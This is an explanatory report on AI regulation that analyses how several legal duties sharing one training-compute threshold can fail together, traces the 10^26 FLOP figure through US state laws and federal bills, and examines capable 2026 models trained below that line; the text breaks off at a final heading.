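# Risks of tying many AI rules to a single shared threshold

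## What a regulatory threshold does, and what changes when duties share one

A regulatory threshold is a number at which a legal duty begins to apply. Such thresholds are common in labour, environmental and consumer law. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence now use them too, since few legislators want the same obligations to fall on a student project and on the largest commercial models. Most AI laws with a numerical threshold base it on the amount of computation a developer used to train the model, and several set the same amount. Duties to report a model, test it and guard it against theft may then all begin at one number, and a model that stays below it, by chance or by design, avoids them all. How much harm this does depends on how well the threshold separates dangerous models from others, and on what the duties are for.

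### Why rules need a line and a stand-in

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier obligations on whoever exceeds it. Its examples show the two usual reasons for setting one. American workplace-safety rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, which spares small firms the cost. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, which lets the regulator's limited staff focus on the platforms where problems would spread furthest.

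Thresholds also give certainty. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, criticize the thresholds used in AI laws but accept that the law needs a bright line. They argue that under a qualitative test with several parts, developers could not tell whether the law covered them, and innovation would suffer.

A threshold provides certainty, but risk changes gradually across it. Two models just either side of the threshold may be alike in every way that matters, yet the law treats them differently. Legislators must also choose something they can measure. This is sometimes easy, as when American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, because a laboratory can measure the substance that does the harm. Whether an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe can't be measured directly, so AI laws rely on a proxy, something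 measurable that a rule uses in place of what it is meant to control.

Any threshold based on a proxy for danger will cover some harmless models, whose developers must then comply for no benefit, and miss some dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also covers more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a proxy that correlates more closely with danger can reduce both errors at once.

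The right threshold depends on the duty. If the duty is to send the regulator a short notice, a false alarm costs almost nothing, so the threshold can be low. If the duty is an expensive audit, the threshold should be higher. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend that AI law attach cheap, provisional requirements to crude proxies and reserve costly, final ones for better proxies. They also recommend higher thresholds for stricter requirements, other things being equal.

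### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on two numbers. The same letters often denote a computer's speed in operations per second, but in the AI laws they stand for a count. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. About 53,000 of them would have to run at that speed for a week to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

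Developers can estimate the total from two facts about the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the fragments of text it reads. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the derivation. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

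training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The formula works well for larger models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the active ones.

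A second method works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders must guess some of the inputs. The Commission lets developers use either, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 of several American laws, but it can determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. For example, a developer whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25.

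Proposals and laws also differ on which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first run on a mass of general data, because later refinement usually added about 1% more compute and developers repeat it many times. The EU's act also counts the later work, including generating synthetic training data. The choice matters more now that later work can take a larger share of the compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training.

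### Why lawmakers chose it

Heim and Koessler's paper, written when the American and European thresholds were new, remains the fullest case for using compute. Developers can work out a model's training compute in advance, because runs on tens of thousands of chips have to be planned. Duties such as protecting a model from theft can therefore apply before there is a model to steal. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only once it is released to the public. Compute is also easy to calculate, and it rises with cost, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost roughly $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run.

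Above all, compute roughly tracked capability. Researchers had found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text, a pattern known as scaling laws, and that models with smaller errors tend to do better at other tasks. A developer who cut compute to stay under a threshold would end up with a weaker model if its methods stayed the same. Developers can more easily adjust a benchmark score without losing much capability.

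Even so, Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with danger, but each correlation is loose. They concluded that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer study, and that the results of that study should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

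Two parts of their case now look weaker. The first is their expectation that companies renting out computing power could confirm developers' figures without seeing any secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures the developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. So far, the claim that the figures are "cheap to check" has held mainly for developers calculating their own.

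The other is the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual. A year later, a study by Erben and colleagues, with Heim as a co-author, stated that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened. Developers were getting more out of refinement after pre-training, synthetic data, and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This kind of change, in which a proxy tracks its object less well while the number in the law stays the same, is called drift. By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, was using pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

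Compute can still be useful as a filter, and Bommasani and colleagues accept it in that role, though they advise against using it alone. Switching to a different measure would not end the problem. Many AI companies tie their own safeguards to capability thresholds, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these also rely on a proxy, using capability to stand in for risk without directly estimating how likely or severe a harm is.

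### Three ways for duties to share a line

A shared threshold uses one proxy and one number to trigger several duties or laws at once. This report calls the resulting dependence "coupling", which arises in three ways.

A statute can attach many duties to one definition. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes that all five duties apply above this threshold, although the developer may contest the presumption and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold.

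A law can also cite another law's definition. For example, a state's purchasing rules could require an outside audit of any "frontier model" as another statute defines that term, without containing a number of their own. If that statute were later amended, the wording of the citation would determine whether the new definition or the old one applied to the purchasing rules.

Finally, separate laws can contain the same number with no legal connection between them. The US Treasury's national security rule on investment in Chinese technology bars certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure the EU uses. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn find no explanation from the US or the EU for the numbers chosen, so the match may be coincidence. An Arizona bill more clearly copies New York's tests for compute, cost and distillation (training one model on another's outputs),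 and the 10^26 threshold has spread through American law in much the same way.

When a dangerous model falls below the threshold, all three arrangements fail in the same way, but they differ in how hard the error is to fix. One amendment fixes a single statute and may fix every law that cites it. If legislatures have each written the number into their own laws, each has to find the error and vote on it separately. Meanwhile, the numbers can diverge, which makes the rules somewhat less simple for developers but also makes the laws less likely to fail together.

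### An illustration with five duties

An example with invented numbers shows how sharing a threshold changes the pattern of failures. Suppose five duties apply to dangerous AI models, and each fails to cover such a model 10% of the time. In one version of the law, each duty has its own proxy (compute, test scores, number of users and so on), and the five proxies err independently. In the other, all five duties use the same proxy and threshold.

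With independent proxies, the chance that all five miss the same model is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the chance that all five catch it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With a shared proxy, all five miss the model 10% of the time and all five catch it the other 90%. The average number of misses per dangerous model is 0.5 in both cases, but sharing a proxy concentrates the misses on the same models.

Real proxies fall between these extremes, because a single cause can make several of them fail together. If a common cause makes all five fail in 2% of cases (a fifth of each duty's misses) and the remaining misses are independent, all five fail together about 2% of the time. That is much less than 10%, but 2,000 times the rate under full independence.

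| For one dangerous model | Independent proxies | A fifth of misses from a common cause | One shared proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five duties apply | 59% | 64% | 90% |
| Some apply and some do not | 41% | 34% | 0% |
| None applies | 0.001% | 2% | 10% |
| Average number of misses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Correlated failures occur when several safeguards fail on the same case because they depend on the same thing. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), from research on automated hiring and lending, measures them by dividing the observed rate at which every decision-maker in a system rejects the same person by the rate expected from chance alone. For the five duties, this ratio is 1 with independent proxies, about 2,000 in the middle column and 10,000 with the shared proxy.

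AI laws that rely on compute thresholds could all fail for the same reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, the computation a model performs when used. A model that gets its abilities from lengthy inference can therefore fall below every threshold. Setting the thresholds at different levels only partly helps. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but below the 10^26 threshold used in other laws, so only the European rules cover it. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would fall below both.

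### When clustering matters

Clustering is dangerous when duties back each other up. If a developer never had to test a hazardous model before release, it would still have to report the first accident to the regulator under an incident-reporting duty, and protect the model from theft under a security duty. The worst outcome is that no duty applies, which in the illustration happens to one dangerous model in 100,000 with independent proxies and one in ten with a shared proxy.

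Other duties work only in combination. A developer might have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and admit an auditor who checks that the plan is being followed. The auditor needs a plan to check, and publishing the plan protects no one if the developer doesn't have to follow it. If five such duties depend on each other, all of them apply 90% of the time with a shared proxy and 59% of the time with five independent ones, so a shared threshold is better. If each duty that fails to apply causes separate harm, regardless of the others, the expected harm is the same under both arrangements.

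Most real packages combine duties that depend on one another with duties that help when another fails. Among the EU's five duties, reducing risks depends heavily on having assessed them, while incident reports are useful precisely when the assessment was wrong or never took place.

The illustration also keeps the miss rate at 10% when the duties share a measure, but sharing may lower it, because regulators may maintain one measure better than five. Suppose the miss rate halves to 5%. The average number of misses per dangerous model then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but all five duties fail together for one dangerous model in 20, which is still 5,000 times as often as with five independent proxies that each miss 10%. In a related result, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when decision-makers such as employers screening applicants all adopt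 the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even though the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. The result does not carry over directly to legal duties, which do not compete for models the way employers compete for applicants.

Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that the common objections fail and that the better ones do not amount to a general case against using a single algorithm. The arithmetic above is not a general case against shared thresholds either, but it is a reason against them where duties are meant to back one another up.

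Sharing a threshold can also raise the miss rate. A notice that takes a developer an afternoon and an audit that costs millions call for different balances between false alarms and misses, and a single threshold can strike only one. If legislators set it high enough to be fair for the audit, some models that a notice would have brought to the regulator's attention go unreported. If they set it low enough for the notice, developers of harmless models have to pay for audits.

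## How the 10^26 line spread through American law

Most American laws and bills on advanced AI now use one threshold, 10^26 operations. It began in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies training very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protection of the finished models against theft and their safety test results. The order set 10^26 as a temporary threshold until the Secretary of Commerce could define which models counted. No model on the market was then known to have crossed it.

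President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but state legislators had already copied its 10^26 threshold. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, but none of the later laws and bills discussed here kept it. Most of those written since 2025 cover only foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data, so they exclude specialized biology models regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

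### California's two attempts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, passed in 2024, repeated the order's number and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations". It also required that training had cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures but, as the law blog Inside Global Tech pointed out, not the cost floor.

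Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it looked only at the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law, *California SB 53* (2025), which uses the same compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law drops the earlier bill's test of model cost and adds a test of the developer's size. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

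SB 53 also specifies what counts toward the total, which the executive order did not. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in later refinement is over the line, at 1.1 × 10^26. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself, so a business that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to be outside the law.

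### What New York gave up to match California

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from such a model (trained on its outputs) at a cost above $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) that replaced the whole article with one built on California's definitions and dropped both the cost floor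 and the distillation clause.

Removing the $100 million cost floor made the law slightly broader. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the floor. As computing got cheaper, the effective threshold would have risen every year without a legislative vote.

Removing the distillation clause narrowed the law. At the same price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the original act could have covered models trained with a fourteenth of the compute that the amended one requires. But its duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have been exempt. The clause mattered mostly for the leading companies' own smaller models, which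 can retain much of the larger models' capability and which those companies often release widely.

New York also gave up a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists a yearly outside audit and whistleblower protections among the losses, but the bill the legislature passed contained neither. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an earlier amendment had already removed the audit. In return, New York adopted California's requirements for reports on each new model and regular summaries of risks from internal use, and added its own registration scheme.

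### Illinois, Congress and South Korea

In 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became the third state law. Its definition of a frontier model, including the treatment of fine-tuning, and its $500 million revenue test match California's almost word for word. It goes further on enforcement by requiring large developers to have a yearly independent audit from January 2028.

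Two federal proposals use the same figure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. It counts fine-tuning toward the 10^26 total, but a company must also have more than $50 million in yearly revenue to count as a frontier developer. In July the same sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists as referred to committee. This bill has no revenue minimum for its basic duties. Its "large" category requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, and the bill also has a higher tier.

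South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. The decree also adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how widely it could threaten life, safety or basic rights. Developers of covered systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and monitor safety incidents.

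| Instrument | Compute figure | Second criterion | Duties that start there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Reports on training, security and test results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Cost over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, ability to shut a model down, audits, incident reports |
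| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for "large" developers | All: model reports, incident reports. Large: published safety framework, internal-risk summaries |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost over $100 million; over $5 million if distilled | Safety protocol, incident reports, ban on deployment at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for "large" developers | As in California, plus registration of large developers, but no whistleblower protections |
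| SB 315, Illinois | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for "large" developers | As in California, plus registration and, from 2028, yearly audits of large developers |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million; over $500 million for "large" developers | Transparency duties, audits by licensed organizations, whistleblower protections |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion for "large" developers | All: model reports, incident reports. Large: published framework, registration, yearly audit |
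| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | Advanced technology and broad risk | Risk management, incident monitoring |

### Duties on developers and duties on models

The three state laws impose some duties on every developer of a frontier model, whatever the company's revenue. A developer must publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also notify the state of serious safety incidents involving its frontier models.

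Other duties apply to the company itself, and only if it is large. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. New York and Illinois also require it to register. The framework has to cover only "the large frontier developer's frontier models", so the company can leave out a dangerous model it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with models below the line but don't require it, and New York's law has no such provision.

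The developer's duties depend on the same compute threshold twice. A company is covered only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its framework then applies only to models above that threshold.

The revenue test creates a second gap that all three states share. A well-funded startup with few customers could train a model above 10^26 without needing a framework in any of them. It would still have lighter duties, but it may not face civil penalties for breaching them. New York's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes California's the same way. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the government seek penalties from any frontier developer that breaches its transparency and reporting rules.

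### A provisional number becomes harder to change

The executive order allowed the Commerce Secretary to replace 10^26 at any time, and SB 1047 would have given a state agency similar freedom starting in 2027. The enacted state laws are more rigid. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. New York's new office for frontier AI may write rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the compute figure. Illinois asks its emergency management agency for recommendations. A federal bill of September 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to a joint resolution of Congress. South Korea's government can amend its decree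 without a new statute.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce power to raise the compute figure but not lower it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Increases can be expected because a fixed threshold will cover many models that nobody worries about if 10^26 becomes an ordinary amount of compute.

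The threshold could also be too high, since better methods can make a model dangerous with less compute. The bill tells the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates models posing catastrophic risk from the rest, but the Under Secretary could not adopt 3 × 10^25 even after concluding that it was the right level. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for these risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this restriction. Congress could then correct a single threshold, instead of three legislatures each correcting their own, but until it did, no state could impose new obligations of these kinds on the models the threshold missed.

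### The case for a common line

Frontier developers release their models nationwide, so every state definition can affect every release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together form a de facto national standard. Cooley advises that a single compliance program for California and New York is feasible, with adjustments. The draft federal Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its supporters expect consistent national standards to support innovation and reduce fragmentation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

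A common threshold should also let developers know whether the rules will apply to them before they spend money on training. SB 53 requires its yearly review to consider whether a company can tell, before training begins, that the law will cover it. The review must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so the statute provides for tying California's definition to a future federal one.

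These benefits don't all depend on the states using the same number. Suppose New York had adopted California's text but set its threshold at 3 × 10^25. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 would know in advance that both laws covered it, and one planning a run of 10^25 would know that neither did. Comparing a planned total with two numbers takes no longer than comparing it with one. But the company does need the states to count compute the same way. If one state included fine-tuning and another left it out, the company would have to keep two totals, and a model could cross one state's threshold months after release. Even the present definition leaves some doubt, because a model that starts at 9 × 10^25 may cross the 10^26 line during later, unplanned refinement.

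The savings from a single compliance program come mainly from common forms. In the example, a developer above both thresholds would write one safety framework and one report per model, and send them to both states. For a model between the two thresholds, the developer could fill in the same template for New York alone. That would still cost something, especially for a company not already covered, but far less than a second compliance program.

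The shared 10^26 threshold has not made compliance uniform either. California allows 15 days to report an ordinary critical incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Registration lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois. Only Illinois requires an audit. For a company already above the threshold, aligning these details would save more work than sharing the threshold does.

Two state laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other, and different thresholds don't cause that. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline. All three states have a procedure for accepting federal incident reporting in place of their own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter, and none of those clauses requires a matching compute figure.

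A state that sets a different threshold could still cause a political problem. Companies tend to run one compliance program nationwide, so the state with the lowest threshold could end up setting the practice for everyone. Preventing that would require a common threshold or a federal law that overrides the states. Whether it is worth preventing depends on whether 10^26 is the right threshold. If 10^26 is too high, a state that goes lower is correcting an error the others share.

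A common number has a few smaller advantages. States could combine their incident statistics because they all covered the same models, and a legislature with little technical staff could borrow a figure that others had already debated. But New York could have kept its distillation clause and still adopted California's forms, definitions and counting method. Large developers would have had to write more reports for New York, but its law would have covered some models that California's misses.

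### How far the coupling goes

Three states now tie incident reports, model reports and published safety frameworks to the 10^26 line. Illinois also ties audits to it, as would both federal proposals. The line indirectly affects security against theft too, because the state laws require each framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased models. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have required licenses to export the weights (the learned parameters) of many unreleased or closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but the department announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

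Some rules still do not use the 10^26 line. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. American export controls on AI chips use measures of the chips themselves, such as their processing performance, so keeping a training run below 10^26 does not exempt a developer from them.

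## Powerful models trained below the line in 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, some of them far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Models below 10^26 fall outside the legal definition of a "frontier model" in California, New York and Illinois, although legislators wrote that definition to pick out the most advanced models. McCandlish explained that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not just from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement.

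### What the disclosure covers

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published the same day, describes reinforcement learning as a second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. California's SB 53 counts that stage toward the training total, and McCandlish clarified that the Anthropic figure does too, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

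McCandlish gave no total for any single model and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. Both omissions matter for models near the line. The two usual ways of estimating compute can differ by a factor of two, so a model at 7 × 10^25 by one method could be at 1.4 × 10^26 by the other. It is also unclear whether Anthropic includes the compute it spends generating synthetic training data.

Outsiders can only guess which models are above the line and which are below it. Vladimir Nesov thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably above it, along with Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, but reworked the estimate after the announcement, assuming they had used a quarter of that.

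Four days before the announcement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put the leading models much higher, at about 10^27 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He and McCandlish could both be right, since McCandlish spoke only of most Claude models. McCandlish can't see rivals' figures but believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. If its rivals do use 10^27, then companies are reaching the frontier with amounts of compute more than ten times apart, and a regulator can tell little from compute alone about which model is more capable. If they use much less, Sacks based his argument about the threshold on a figure that is far too high.

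The disagreement also bears on whether anyone can enforce the threshold. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. AI companies generally keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a downside. Before he published it, nobody outside Anthropic could be sure that the law didn't cover most of the company's 2026 models, and outsiders still can't list the ones it didn't cover.

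### Which duties lapse below the line

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has trained two models. Model A took 2 × 10^26 operations. Model B, which is newer, took only 8 × 10^25 operations but is just as capable, thanks to better methods. Under SB 53, the company is a "large frontier developer" because of model A, and it remains one after moving on to model B because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. It must therefore keep publishing and following a safety framework, but almost everything the law requires it to write or report concerns only model A.

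| Duty under SB 53 | Model A (2 × 10^26) | Model B (8 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, including protection of unreleased models against theft | Must cover it | May leave it out |
| Public report at release | Required | Not required |
| Notice to the state of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Not required |
| Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
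| Whistleblower protection for employees | Applies | Doubtful for warnings about this model alone |

LexBlog supports the entry on incidents, and the official digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text* supports the one on risk summaries. The last row is less clear because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. The company's employees are still protected if they report violations of the act, but an employee who warned only that model B was dangerous might not be.

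Large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but a company can't be penalized over model B under duties that don't cover it. If the company had never begun training a model above the line, it would have no duties under the act at all, however capable model B was.

The legislature foresaw that its definition might become too narrow. In a finding in the act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The finding does not address a case like Anthropic's, in which a leading company reached the frontier with less compute than the law's threshold.

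### Why the same capability takes less training compute

McCandlish stresses the role of better algorithms. More efficient training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available to Anthropic in 2026 reduce the operations needed by a factor of about three. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations, well above the line, would now need about 10^26, which is at the line. McCandlish expects such gains to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

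Distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher", can save far more computation. In an invented example with realistic numbers, a teacher uses 400 billion parameters for each token and writes 2 trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, writing the text takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations. A student with 50 billion parameters that trains on all of it, at six operations per parameter per token, uses another 6 × 10^23. The total is 2.2 × 10^24, about a forty-fifth of the American line, so the student would be below the line whether or not the law counted the operations used to write the text. SB 53 does not appear to count the teacher's own training, because the student is a new model and not a modification of the teacher.

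Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists three other ways to derive a cheap model from an expensive one. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer digits, and pruning deletes those that contribute least. Sparse upcycling copies parts of a trained model several times to build a new model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. SB 53 deals with these methods better than with distillation. If a company alters its own frontier model in any of these ways, the compute from the original training run should still count, so the new version should still be a frontier model.

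Developers also save compute by building on existing models. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe three ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of one, or enlarging one and continuing its training. Reuse across companies exposes a gap in SB 53. Say one company trains an open model, which anyone may download, with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another company trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But the law applies only to a company that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on such a model. Neither company meets that test, so on a plain reading neither is a frontier developer that must report on the model.

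Finally, developers can move computation from training to answering. A model may reason at length before it replies, or write many answers and select the best, and either method can make up for a smaller training run. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass but only 10^24 if it computes for longer on each question. The trade-off varies a good deal between tasks. None of the laws based on training compute would count the operations used in answering. A model with 50 billion parameters that works through a million tokens on one problem performs about 10^17 operations, so a billion such problems would take as many operations as a training run at the American line.

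These causes compound, because a developer can use a better algorithm to train a student model on a teacher's outputs, start from a model it already has, and let the result reason for an hour. When better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs, legislators can compensate reasonably well by lowering the line by the same factor. Lowering the line does much less about distillation and long reasoning, which can put a capable model a hundredfold below it.

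### More models above the line as well

Some powerful models now fall below 10^26, and ordinary ones are on course to exceed it. The research group Epoch AI tracks both, using its own estimates where companies publish no totals. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to cross the threshold, sixteen months after the Biden administration set it. Epoch also projects about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would mean the number nearly doubles every year.

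The Center for Data Innovation was still citing these forecasts in late August 2026. McCandlish's announcement is a reason to treat them with more caution, since he said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. If the estimates for other companies are also too high, fewer models are above the line than counted, and the forecast rise will come later. The rise is still likely because chips keep getting cheaper.

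A growing number of models covered by the rules is not a problem if the additional models are also dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation argues that if they aren't, their developers face a "compliance tax" and rules meant to be exceptional become less targeted.

Whether the law should cover a model with a fixed level of capability depends on what the law is for. The California Department of Technology has to review the definition "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier", which is a relative test. Under that test, the threshold should rise as training runs grow, to keep the category small. The act's concern with catastrophic risk suggests an absolute test, because a model able to help cause mass casualties is no safer when better models exist. As algorithms improve, developers can build such a model with less compute, so the threshold should fall. Because one number can't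 both rise and fall, legislators who want a short list of leading companies for expensive audits and a long list of hazardous models for incident reports need two numbers, or two different measures.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

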